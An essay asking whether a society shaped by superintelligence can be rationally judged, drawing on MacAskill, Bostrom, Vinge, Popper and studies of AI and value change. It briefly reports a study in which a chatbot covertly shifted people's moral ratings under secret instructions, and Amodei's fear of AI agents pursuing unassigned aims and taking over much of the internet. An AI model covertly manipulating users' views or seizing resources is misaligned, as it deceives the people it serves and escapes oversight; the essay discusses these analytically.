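# Can futures shaped by superintelligence be rationally compared with the present?

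## What would it mean to compare our world with one shaped by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at all or nearly all kinds of thinking. No such system exists yet. Many people who work on AI expect that one would speed up science and technology so much that customs, institutions and moral ideas would change too, perhaps within a few years. People living now might find the resulting society as strange as a medieval peasant would find today's. It is therefore far from obvious that anyone can give good reasons in advance for thinking that society would be better or worse than the present one.

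"Superintelligence" also has looser meanings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, uses the word for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a slightly lower bar (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A US executive order of September 2026 goes much further and renames AI in general "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). That label would include ordinary chatbots, which the argument is not about.

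### A century in a decade

The case for expecting fast change starts from research labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows about 4 percent a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold. This is because each year there is about two and a half times as much computing power, and a given amount of it can run roughly ten times as many copies of a model of fixed ability. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

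Discoveries do not increase in proportion to the number of researchers, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and get in one another's way when they work side by side. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, research effort rises ten-million-fold. They then lower their estimate of progress, because drug trials and particle accelerators take time no matter how intelligent the planners are. They still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not, as long as nobody agrees to slow down.

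In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill admitted that superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) do not share many of his views. Events since then have mostly supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) collected a series of shortened forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Many people are still sceptical, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that people are having the right argument.

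To illustrate the speed of change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier course. New political and moral ideas arrive just as quickly, including fascism, decolonisation, universal human rights, two waves of feminism and animal rights. Somebody who went away in 1925 and came back in 1935 would struggle to understand the new technology, and would probably find it even harder to understand the beliefs that everyone now took for granted.

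The exercise is an illustration and doesn't show how fast change will really happen. Its inventors point out that it is also misleading in one respect, because people would still think, argue and sleep at the old rate. They suggest a closer comparison, a century of ordinary technical change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill asks his listeners to imagine the technology of 2125 in place by 2035, which would leave society ten years to think about it.

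In a note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the last thousand years might be a better comparison than a single century, with evolution, atheism, democracy and the campaign against slavery all arriving within a decade. On the podcast, MacAskill pictured a medieval king who has to replace bows and arrows with atomic weapons while still absorbing the news from two months earlier that he descends from monkeys.

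### The villager and the city

Suppose someone asks a villager in thirteenth-century England whether modern Leeds is a better place to live than his village. He works a few strips of land, owes labour to a lord, has buried several children and has never gone further than the market town. He is sensible, but he lacks most of what he would need to compare the two places.

He lacks some facts that somebody could simply tell him, such as that nearly every child born in Leeds lives to grow up and that hardly any adult there grows food. Pensions, viruses, careers and the right to privacy would be harder to explain, because he lacks the concepts needed to understand them. He also lacks experience. He has never spent a day among thousands of strangers or an evening alone in a warm, bright room, and no description will teach him whether he would find that room restful or lonely. Nor does he share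 the city's values. He may believe that the point of life is to save one's soul and keep one's proper place, and so judge Leeds solely by how few people there pray.

People in real past societies would have reacted in much the same way. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) remarks that many earlier societies would be aghast at the modern world's loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtue, and at its lack of respect for elders. The villager could in time learn the facts and concepts, and even gain the experience, but nothing guarantees that he would then change his values.

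A society's *outlook* is the connected body of values, concepts and practices by which it lives. A *cultural gap* is a difference in outlook so large that members of one society cannot readily understand or judge life in the other. People may still be able to cross such a gap. The villager's grandchildren would do so without noticing if they went to school in Leeds.

People today can learn less about the future than the villager could about Leeds, because no traveller can come back from a society that does not exist. But they know that outlooks change and have a long record of earlier changes to study, whereas he had little such knowledge or evidence.

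### Four questions

It is tempting to ask simply whether the villager "can compare" the two places. That runs together four questions, which in the case of superintelligence are these:

1. Can we foresee the future society?
2. Can we imagine living in it?
3. Are we entitled to judge it?
4. Is there a fact about which society is better?

A person can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose an angel gives the villager accurate tables of the population, laws and diseases of England in 2026. He can now foresee a great deal about that society, but he still has no idea what daily life there is like. Suppose the angel also takes his daughter to live in Leeds for a year, never tells her where or when she is, and brings her home. She can imagine city life in detail but can't tell whether her own country will ever come to it. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed that the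 future beyond superintelligence becomes unknowable, he was talking mainly about foresight.

Someone can know what the future will be like and still lack a standard for judging it. MacAskill describes a possible future in which humans live among trillions of AI beings, but he told 80,000 Hours, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." Similarly, a historian may know daily life in samurai Japan intimately and still hesitate to condemn it by standards that nobody there held. People can also sometimes judge what they cannot imagine. Most people cannot imagine what it was like to be a slave on a sugar plantation, but they are entitled to call the plantation evil.

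There might also be a fact about which society is better that nobody is in a position to know. MacAskill thinks people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and in the same essays he argues that some futures are many times better than others. These two views are compatible. Conversely, someone might understand two societies thoroughly and conclude that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers call such societies incomparable. A fact about which society is better need not be a moral truth that holds whatever people think. People who reject such truths can ask instead, as MacAskill suggests, what they would prefer after some ideal process of reflection.

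### Rankings with reasons

A rational comparison is a ranking supported by reasons. If the villager says "England will be full of such places", he may well be right, but he has made a prediction without ranking the city against the village. If he shudders at the traffic and says "Horrible", he ranks the city below the village, but from a gut reaction that he has given nobody, including himself, a reason to trust. He makes a rational comparison if he says that the city is better for his children's bodies, because they would live, and worse for their souls, because no one would teach them to pray, and that the soul matters more. Most people in Leeds would reject his premises, but they can see what the ranking is based on and what to argue with him about.

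So a comparison can be rational without being correct or complete. A person can have excellent reasons for judging Leeds better than the village on child deaths, yet have no view about which is better overall. The shudder could still become a reason if he worked out what he was reacting to.

### Societies and the lives in them

"Is it a better place to live?" is ambiguous. The question could be whether the villager would be better off if he moved there at forty, with no trade and speaking an English that nobody understood. It could be whether someone born in Leeds has a better life than someone born in the village. Or it could be whether Leeds belongs to the better society, counting everything it does and everything done on its behalf. The answers can differ, because he could be miserable in a city where the natives do well, and they could do well even if their society does a great deal of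 harm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think modern society may be an example of this, because the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing and leave the world no better overall than it was centuries ago. One can dispute the weight they give to animals, but anyone who accepts it can consistently say both that almost any human would do better to be born now and that the world has not improved.

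Population size raises a similar difficulty. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that ranks populations of different sizes. Its "total view" ranks them by the sum of their members' wellbeing, so an enormous population of modest lives can outrank a small one of splendid lives. "Critical-level" views may reverse that ranking, because they count in a population's favour only the part of each person's wellbeing above some positive threshold. People who disagree about which view is right can still agree about which lives are better to live.

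Ranking the lives is also difficult because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say it must feel good, others that the person must get what they want, and others that it must also contain things like knowledge and friendship. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that these standards mostly lead to the same rankings today, because money, health and education help people meet all of them. But a civilisation able to design new kinds of being might create creatures in permanent bliss who knew nothing and loved nobody, and their lives would go well by the first standard but badly by the third.

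### Speeding up, slowing down, steering

Decisions that people are making now depend on such rankings, some more than others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens a launch of superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He asks what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for the sake of people already alive. If they can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching raises their life expectancy so long as the risk is below about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40. Years can also differ in quality, so Bostrom gives a year of life before superintelligence the weight q₀ and a year after it the weight q₁. With m₀ and m₁ for the yearly risk of death before and after, launching at once beats never launching if the risk of catastrophe, x, satisfies

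x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Setting the ratio of q₁ to q₀ requires someone to compare the quality of lives across a cultural gap. The ratio matters less when superintelligence would add many more years. If it offered 1,400 years of life instead of 40, the acceptable risk would still be about 94 percent even if each of those years were worth half a present year. If it offered only 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent for years of equal quality and 67 percent if the later years were twice as good. If they were half as good, even a perfectly safe launch would be a mistake. Bostrom assumes that both weights are positive and lie on one scale, but a person living before superintelligence may be unable to establish this.

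In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that such calculations leave out much of what people care about, including the wish to live in a world they understand. The reply was that people do have such preferences. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

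MacAskill uses a calculation to argue for improving the futures in which humanity survives, rather than only making survival more likely. For illustration, he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at 80 percent and the value of the future, if humanity does survive, at 10 percent of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as it could be would gain 80 percent of the missing 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. He concedes that this is probably harder to do. The argument depends mostly on the 10 percent figure, which means that having such a future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of the best future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Few people can have a settled opinion about whether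 the two are equally good.

The case for slowing down depends less on this comparison. Amodei fears that within a year a swarm of AI agents pursuing aims nobody gave them could take over much of the internet, and people can want to prevent that without a theory of the good society. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a stop or a pause and proposes, among other things, legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. But how much delay is worth accepting does depend on what kind of future follows it. Delay could postpone cures, for example, and Amodei's own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

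There is no agreement about who should decide whether and how fast to develop superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for AI companies at the White House in September 2026 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry, including Amodei, set the pace. The Future of Life Institute's statement, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), would prohibit superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. That public support is worth little unless people can form some reasoned view of the society they are agreeing to.

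## How could superintelligence change values as well as technology?

New technologies have often changed what people think is right and wrong, usually without anyone intending it. Philosophers use the term *techno-moral change* for changes in moral beliefs or practices that technology brings about, whether or not the new beliefs are right. Technology is seldom the only cause, because religion, law and ideology also affect what people think of a new device. But its influence has been large enough that past cases give some idea of how superintelligence might change values too.

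### Six mechanisms

In 2023 John Danaher and Henrik Sætra, who study the ethics of technology, listed six mechanisms of techno-moral change. Two concern decisions, three concern relationships and one concerns perception. A reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, calls the list useful and adds an account of the role of moral concepts.

A technology can give people a new option. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after its brain had stopped working, so surgeons could transplant organs that would once have been lost. Most ethicists decided that this was permissible, preferably with the patient's prior consent, and doctors adopted a new definition of death. The reply to Danaher and Sætra uses this case to argue that a technology's moral effects depend on the concepts people apply to it, here the concept of brain death. Suppose a superintelligence found a way to record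 a living brain and rebuild the person from the recording. Destroying somebody's body might then count as murder or as something more like assault, depending on how people defined death.

Technology also changes the consequences of existing options. Couples who have sex without contraception for a year have a more than 85 percent chance of pregnancy, and effective contraception cuts it to below 5 percent. Once contraception had made sex outside marriage safer, the taboo against it weakened in many countries. Superintelligence might similarly weaken the belief that people have a duty to work. Many people look down on anyone who could earn a living and doesn't, but if machines did every job better and more cheaply, idleness would no longer burden anyone else.

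New relationships raise the question of what the parties owe each other. Transport and telephones put people in touch with distant strangers, and many began to treat those strangers by the rules they already applied to neighbours. The society MacAskill imagines, with trillions of AI beings, would have to decide whether a promise to one of them is binding and whether deleting one counts as killing.

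Technology changes what people in existing relationships expect of one another. Washing machines and ready meals made it easier for women to take jobs, and in time people came to expect it. Some historians of housework doubt that the machines saved much labour, because families began to expect cleaner clothes. Email created a duty to reply promptly, which some countries have since limited by law. If every household had a medical adviser far better than any doctor, a parent who relied on her own judgement about a feverish child might seem negligent.

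Technology can also change values by shifting the balance of power. Before about 2000, Americans buying a car usually dealt with a salesman who knew much more than they did about cars and prices and often lied. Once buyers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up, salesmen became more honest. Cameras have given power to both governments and citizens, since governments use them to watch citizens and citizens use them to film police brutality. A government whose AI systems did all the work and all the fighting would no longer need its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and its officials might come to think they owed the public less.

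Finally, technology changes how people see a situation. Ultrasound scans show the foetus as a separate being and as a possible patient. They probably strengthened the conviction of people who already thought of it as a child, while others may have come to see abortion as a way of preventing a disease. A superintelligence might build a device that let people feel what a pig feels in a slaughterhouse, and many of them would presumably find eating pork harder to defend.

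One technology can work through several of these mechanisms, and its effects can spread. On one account, contraception made sex outside marriage so normal that more unmarried couples had children, because contraception was not always used and sometimes failed, and unmarried parenthood then became respectable too. Few people would have predicted that effect. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, hundreds of inventions would be having effects like these at once, and interacting with each other.

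### What becomes of a value

The resulting changes are of several kinds, and Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives examples of most of them. In England, illegitimacy was a grave moral matter until the early twentieth century, and Hopster thinks it now has no moral significance there. Chastity has lost much of its importance in the West since the 1960s. Sustainability has become more important. Hardly anyone had clearly described it as a value before the last decades of the twentieth century, and now people feel guilty about flying. Privacy has remained a value, but its meaning has shifted from physical seclusion towards control over information. The villager from the thirteenth century might well have wanted seclusion, but he could not have had an opinion about who should see his browsing history.

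Sometimes people keep the same values but rank them differently, as when worry about the climate leads them to accept the risks of nuclear power. Sometimes they extend moral concern to more beings or withdraw it from some. Hopster mentions the higher moral status that several animal species now have.

These changes would make a future society hard to judge in different ways. If its members shared the values of people today but ranked them differently, the two sides could still follow each other's arguments. If its members had stopped moralising something that people now hold sacred, a visitor from the present would see a terrible loss, while the members would see nothing of interest. A society with a new value would be even harder to judge, because the visitor might lack the concept and overlook what the society was proudest of.

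Danaher, who calls the systematic study of future values axiological futurism, suggests that the goods a society can recognise come from a fairly settled list that includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and health. If so, entirely new values should be rare. Hopster objects that sustainability does not seem to reduce to anything on such a list. A defender of Danaher could reply that sustainability is just concern for the health and pleasure of people not yet born. That may be right, but if every new value can be redescribed to fit the list, the list gives little help to someone trying to anticipate the next one. Hopster prefers to start from history, and suggests that because moral norms often arise in response to problems of living together, the biggest problems ahead are a good guide to where morality will change.

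### Energy and the donkey

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), turns a similar idea into a theory of the last twenty thousand years. He begins with a student dig he joined in 1982 in the Greek village of Assiros. An old man, Mr. George, rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and Mr. George replied that she didn't have a donkey. His behaviour would have looked selfish in Birmingham, but in Assiros it seemed so natural that the question apparently struck him as silly.

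Morris attributes the difference to how societies get their energy. Foragers, who live mainly on wild plants and animals, tend to value equality and to tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers tend to value hierarchy and to tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas tend to favour most kinds of equality and to tolerate very little violence. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence keeps falling as people capture more energy, whereas tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls with fossil fuels.

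A kind of selection drives all this. In *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review of the book, Pitetti (2017) summarises the argument: farming communities with farming values were more likely to survive than those with other values, so in the end nearly all farming societies held them. On this view, Mr. George had the values of a farming society and Morris those of a fossil-fuel society. Morris infers that people will fairly soon find their present values unhelpful and adopt others, and that moral philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for everyone may be wasting their time.

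The theory supports the expectation that a great change in how people live will bring a great change in what they value. It is weaker support for predictions about superintelligence in particular, because three stages are a small sample from which to predict a fourth, and Morris looks only at attitudes to equality, hierarchy and violence, though he suspects that other values would show similar patterns. Speed is also a problem, because selection among communities needs many communities and a long time for some of them to fail. If a century of technical change took ten years, unsuitable values would have little time to die out, and people might live for a while with values that suited neither the old conditions nor the new ones.

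In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), a reply published in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that what a society values may not be valuable. Even if everyone in Assiros thought it right for Mr. George to ride, the arrangement might still have wronged his wife. Explaining why farmers believe in hierarchy does not show that hierarchy is good, even for farmers, any more than explaining why people once believed the sun went round the earth shows that it did.

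If the distinction is sound, Morris's evidence cannot show that moral philosophers are wasting their time, because all of it concerns what people held valuable. The distinction matters just as much for superintelligence. Suppose someone could prove that by 2040 nearly everyone will be content for machines to choose their careers and spouses. That would be a fact about people's opinions, and one could still ask whether they had learned something or lost something. Even if no moral truths are independent of opinion, the farmers of Assiros could still be mistaken about what they would value after careful reflection.

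### Five minutes with a chatbot

AI can already shift moral judgements a little. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

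In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario under secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and picked a direction at random if it was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, which served as a control, a second chatbot made small talk about things like cats and dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenarios once more. Only 26 of them had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness as well as leniency, and their average ratings were these:

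| Condition | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation and counts as large from about 0.8. Just after the chat, d was 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency. Two weeks later, it was 2.27 for strictness (the abstract gives 2.07) and 1.04 for leniency. The advantage over small talk was much smaller on a combined index of movement in the chatbot's intended direction, with d at 0.18 just after the chat and 0.41 at follow-up. In the raw ratings, which are easier to interpret, people became stricter by a point and a quarter on a nine-point scale, or more lenient by less than half a point.

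The immediate effect looks real, because when Teng and colleagues split the small-talk scenarios by high and low first ratings, neither group's ratings changed during the five minutes. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. By the follow-up, high ratings in the small-talk condition had fallen too. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

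The study's design does not support two other conclusions. Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than ordinary human influence, but no participant discussed the scenarios with a human. Because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, the researchers also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation. Nobody seems to have asked participants whether they thought the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

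Even if all the shifts lasted, they were only in how strongly people condemned some fairly minor offences, which the experimenters had chosen because earlier raters put them near the middle of the scale. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted. Nobody gained a new moral concept or stopped thinking of favouritism as a moral matter. A slight nudge could still matter if a billion people received it every day and it always pushed them in the same direction. But this chatbot made strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter, so across a whole population it would mostly have made opinions more alike.

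### A model of assistants that remember

An assistant could also slow moral change down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of a society in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point V in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 of them shared by the whole society and 20 local to a group. The assistant keeps its own estimate, M, of the person's values. A third point, E, stands for the values that would work best in present conditions, and it moves as conditions change. At each step of the simulation a person's values change according to this rule:

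new V = V + random exploration + s × (average V of neighbours − V) + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The last three terms are pulls. Neighbours pull the person towards their own average with strength s, the assistant pulls towards its estimate with strength α, and experience of the world pulls towards E with strength w. Meanwhile the assistant updates its estimate at a learning rate λ:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

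Because M is a running average of what the person used to value, it is always somewhat out of date. The assistant therefore drags the person back towards a former self. For one person without neighbours or random exploration, in a world where E moves at a steady speed v, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far that person's values eventually trail behind E. Their result can be written as

distance behind = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

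In the standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so having an assistant doubles the distance. With w at 0.05, the person's lag grows from 20 steps to 40. If α is 0.5, the lag is 120 steps. Faster learning by the assistant shortens the lag, but no positive value of α removes it.

Under the formula, an assistant also does more harm when the world changes faster. The model scores how well a person's values fit the world, with 1 as a perfect fit. At the standard speed of 0.002 per step, an assistant makes little difference, lowering the score only from about 0.997 to 0.987. At ten times that speed, a person scores about 0.73 without an assistant and about 0.28 with one. Few people would notice the problem, because people in the model trust an assistant according to how well it matches them, however badly both fit the world. At the tenfold speed they would still use it about four times out of five.

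Sudden shocks have a similar effect. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved E a long way in a single step. People whose assistants had a weak pull on them (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) kept their outdated values and kept using the assistants. In another version, where institutions adjust to what people already value, assistants with a strong pull slow change across the whole society. Tomašev and colleagues treat these results as a warning about lock-in, where values become very hard to change. They propose assistants that loosen their pull when the world shifts and update their picture of the user faster.

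Most of this follows from two assumptions. The first is that the assistant learns only from the person's past values. The Hong Kong chatbot had its own target and pushed people away from what they had just said. Whether AI speeds up moral change or holds it back may depend largely on which sort of system people use and who sets its aims. The second assumption is that E is always the right place to be. If a society were sliding towards cruelty, the model would score people who slid with it as well adapted and count an assistant that held them back as a harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that attachment to old values may protect people in some catastrophes. Korsgaard's distinction also applies here, because the values that succeed under given conditions need not be good.

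The model leaves out some of the ways a civilisation can change. Its 60 dimensions are fixed from the start, so a simulated society can care more or less about the values on its list but cannot discover a new one, such as sustainability. The model also has no births or deaths, which Tomašev and colleagues say limits it to changes within a generation. Real moral change often depends on people who grow up under the new arrangements and see them as normal. In England, illegitimacy lost its stigma over several generations, and many of the people who had disapproved most strongly never changed their minds.

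## How much of such a society can be foreseen?

Hardly anyone predicted how contraception and email would change people's morals, though the changes are easy to explain now. Some writers think superintelligence would make prediction impossible, while others think people could still work out a good deal in advance about the society it produced.

### The opaque wall

The best-known argument that prediction must fail is from Vinge (1993). People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that did this much faster would accelerate progress again and build still more intelligent machines in still less time. Vinge thought the result would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals. At that point, which he called the Singularity, people would have to discard their old models of the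 world. He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to describe future technology in detail already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

In one of his novels, Vinge calls the Singularity a place where extrapolation breaks down and people need new models that are beyond their intelligence. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage and remarks that people had begun to treat what lies beyond it as unknowable, which is worse than unknown. More study can help only with what is merely unknown.

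Vinge thinks the wall would require "strong superhumanity", which involves some kind of thinking that people lack. A mind like a human's that merely ran very fast would have only "weak superhumanity". He asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, but a dog that has no idea what a mortgage is may still know that its owner comes home at six and will feed it. Likewise, people will fail to foresee many things if greater minds shape events, but Vinge would need a further argument to show that they will foresee nothing.

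Vinge himself foresaw quite a lot. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster. He expected laws against the technology to fail because its military and economic advantages would tempt someone else to build it. Even beyond the point where he thought prediction would fail, he pictured minds that exchange thoughts at enormous rates and selves whose parts can be copied and merged. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Thirty-three years later, that window is still open, and the most aggressive forecasts made in 2026 fall inside it.

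### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument that does not depend on machines at all. His target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which one can work out its future course, and Marx was one of the people he had in mind. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where it has five steps:

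1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A society that could say today what it will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the same preface, Popper held that no predictor of any kind can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

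McDonough illustrates the argument with Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx had the further problem that capitalists could read his published account of what was wrong with capitalism and fix some of it. Forecasts about AI are just as public, so they too can prompt changes that make them wrong.

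Popper's third step goes further than his premises allow. If knowledge strongly influences history, then whatever depends on new knowledge is hard to predict, but some things depend on it very little. Nobody can say what medicine will be like in 2090, yet the number of people over 70 in that year cannot exceed the number of people alive now, unless somebody learns to copy adults. That exception lends Popper some support, since it depends on new knowledge. An article in Mises Wire attacks the second step as well, arguing that someone could foresee television without knowing how to build one, and that much of what people know now will still be known later. In *Historical Laws*, Herbert Marcuse thought Popper had announced the collapse of historicism prematurely.

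Popper did allow predictions, like those economists make, that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. "If machines can do every job for less than it costs to feed a worker, wages will fall" is a prediction of this kind, whether or not it is true. His argument therefore counts against claims to know the whole course of life after superintelligence, and much less against conditional claims about one part of it.

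Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), restricts the argument to radically new ideas, which makes it harder to escape. His example, which he credits to Popper, is a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Premise by premise, the argument runs:

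1. To predict an invention, a person has to say what it will be.
2. If the invention consists in a radically new concept, saying what it will be means working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is making the invention.
4. So nobody can predict such an invention before somebody has made it.

Jules Verne's flying machines are not a counterexample to MacIntyre's argument, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. A prophet who is right by luck is not a counterexample either, because MacIntyre is concerned only with predictions that people have good grounds for.

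He also applies the argument outside science, to Greek tragedy and to Luther's doctrine of justification by faith. The argument should apply to new values too. Someone in 1850 who predicted that people would come to care about sustainability, in the present sense, would have had to explain what it was, and so would have been the first to propose it. If the society that follows superintelligence is proudest of something radically new, nobody can list it now. But people can predict *that* new values will appear, and perhaps which problems will prompt them.

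MacIntyre overreaches when he turns to mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could pick out even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's proof leaves open whether a program could do this for some formulas, which is all a forecaster needs.

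MacIntyre thinks human affairs are also unpredictable because people cannot predict decisions they have yet to make, because rivals try to outguess one another, and because of accidents, like the molehill that killed William III. Computers that could reflect, compete and choose would have the same trouble predicting one another. Events in a world with many superintelligences might therefore surprise all of them.

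But he makes a useful concession. Suppose a chess player has learned from experience that he and his identical twin always make the same moves in endgames. He hears that his twin faced his current position yesterday. Before deciding, he can predict that he will make the move his twin made, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. So a person may be able to predict an event under one description but not under another.

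### The win and the moves

Anyone watching a much stronger player can make a similar prediction. The builders of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which move it would choose each turn. If they had, they could have beaten the champion themselves. They could predict only that Deep Blue would try to win, according to *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019).

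Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. At most, this proof rules out precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance. Someone with a copy of the system could also run it to see what it decides, though they would be relying on its intelligence rather than their own.

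Chess is a favourable case for prediction because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as a win. Suppose a government told an obedient superintelligence to end road deaths. Citizens could be confident that the deaths would stop, but they would not know whether the superintelligence would redesign cars, move the cities or persuade everyone to stay at home. The choice of method is most of what matters to someone wondering whether they would like the resulting society. As Yampolskiy notes, there are infinitely many ways of reaching any desirable state of the world, and most of them have bad side effects.

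Physical limits allow some predictions about agents even when nobody knows their goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposes starting with what the laws of physics rule out. For example, no amount of intelligence should enable anyone to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. A sceptic can reply that people in the tenth century were badly wrong about what was possible, and that current physics may be wrong too. Even if current physics is right, it rules out very little of interest here, since both peaceful and brutal societies are physically possible.

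Incentives narrow the possibilities further. Almost any ambitious project needs energy and materials, so powerful agents with very different goals will probably try to get both. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could tell that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy reproduces, Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, he would expect economic rationality to explain part of their behaviour.

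Bostrom also suggests a way to predict what kind of world the agents would build. Those who control very advanced technology could make the world fit their values closely. One could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when somebody creates the first superintelligence, and ask which state of the world would best satisfy each value. Bostrom calls these states attractors and expects the world to settle into one of them.

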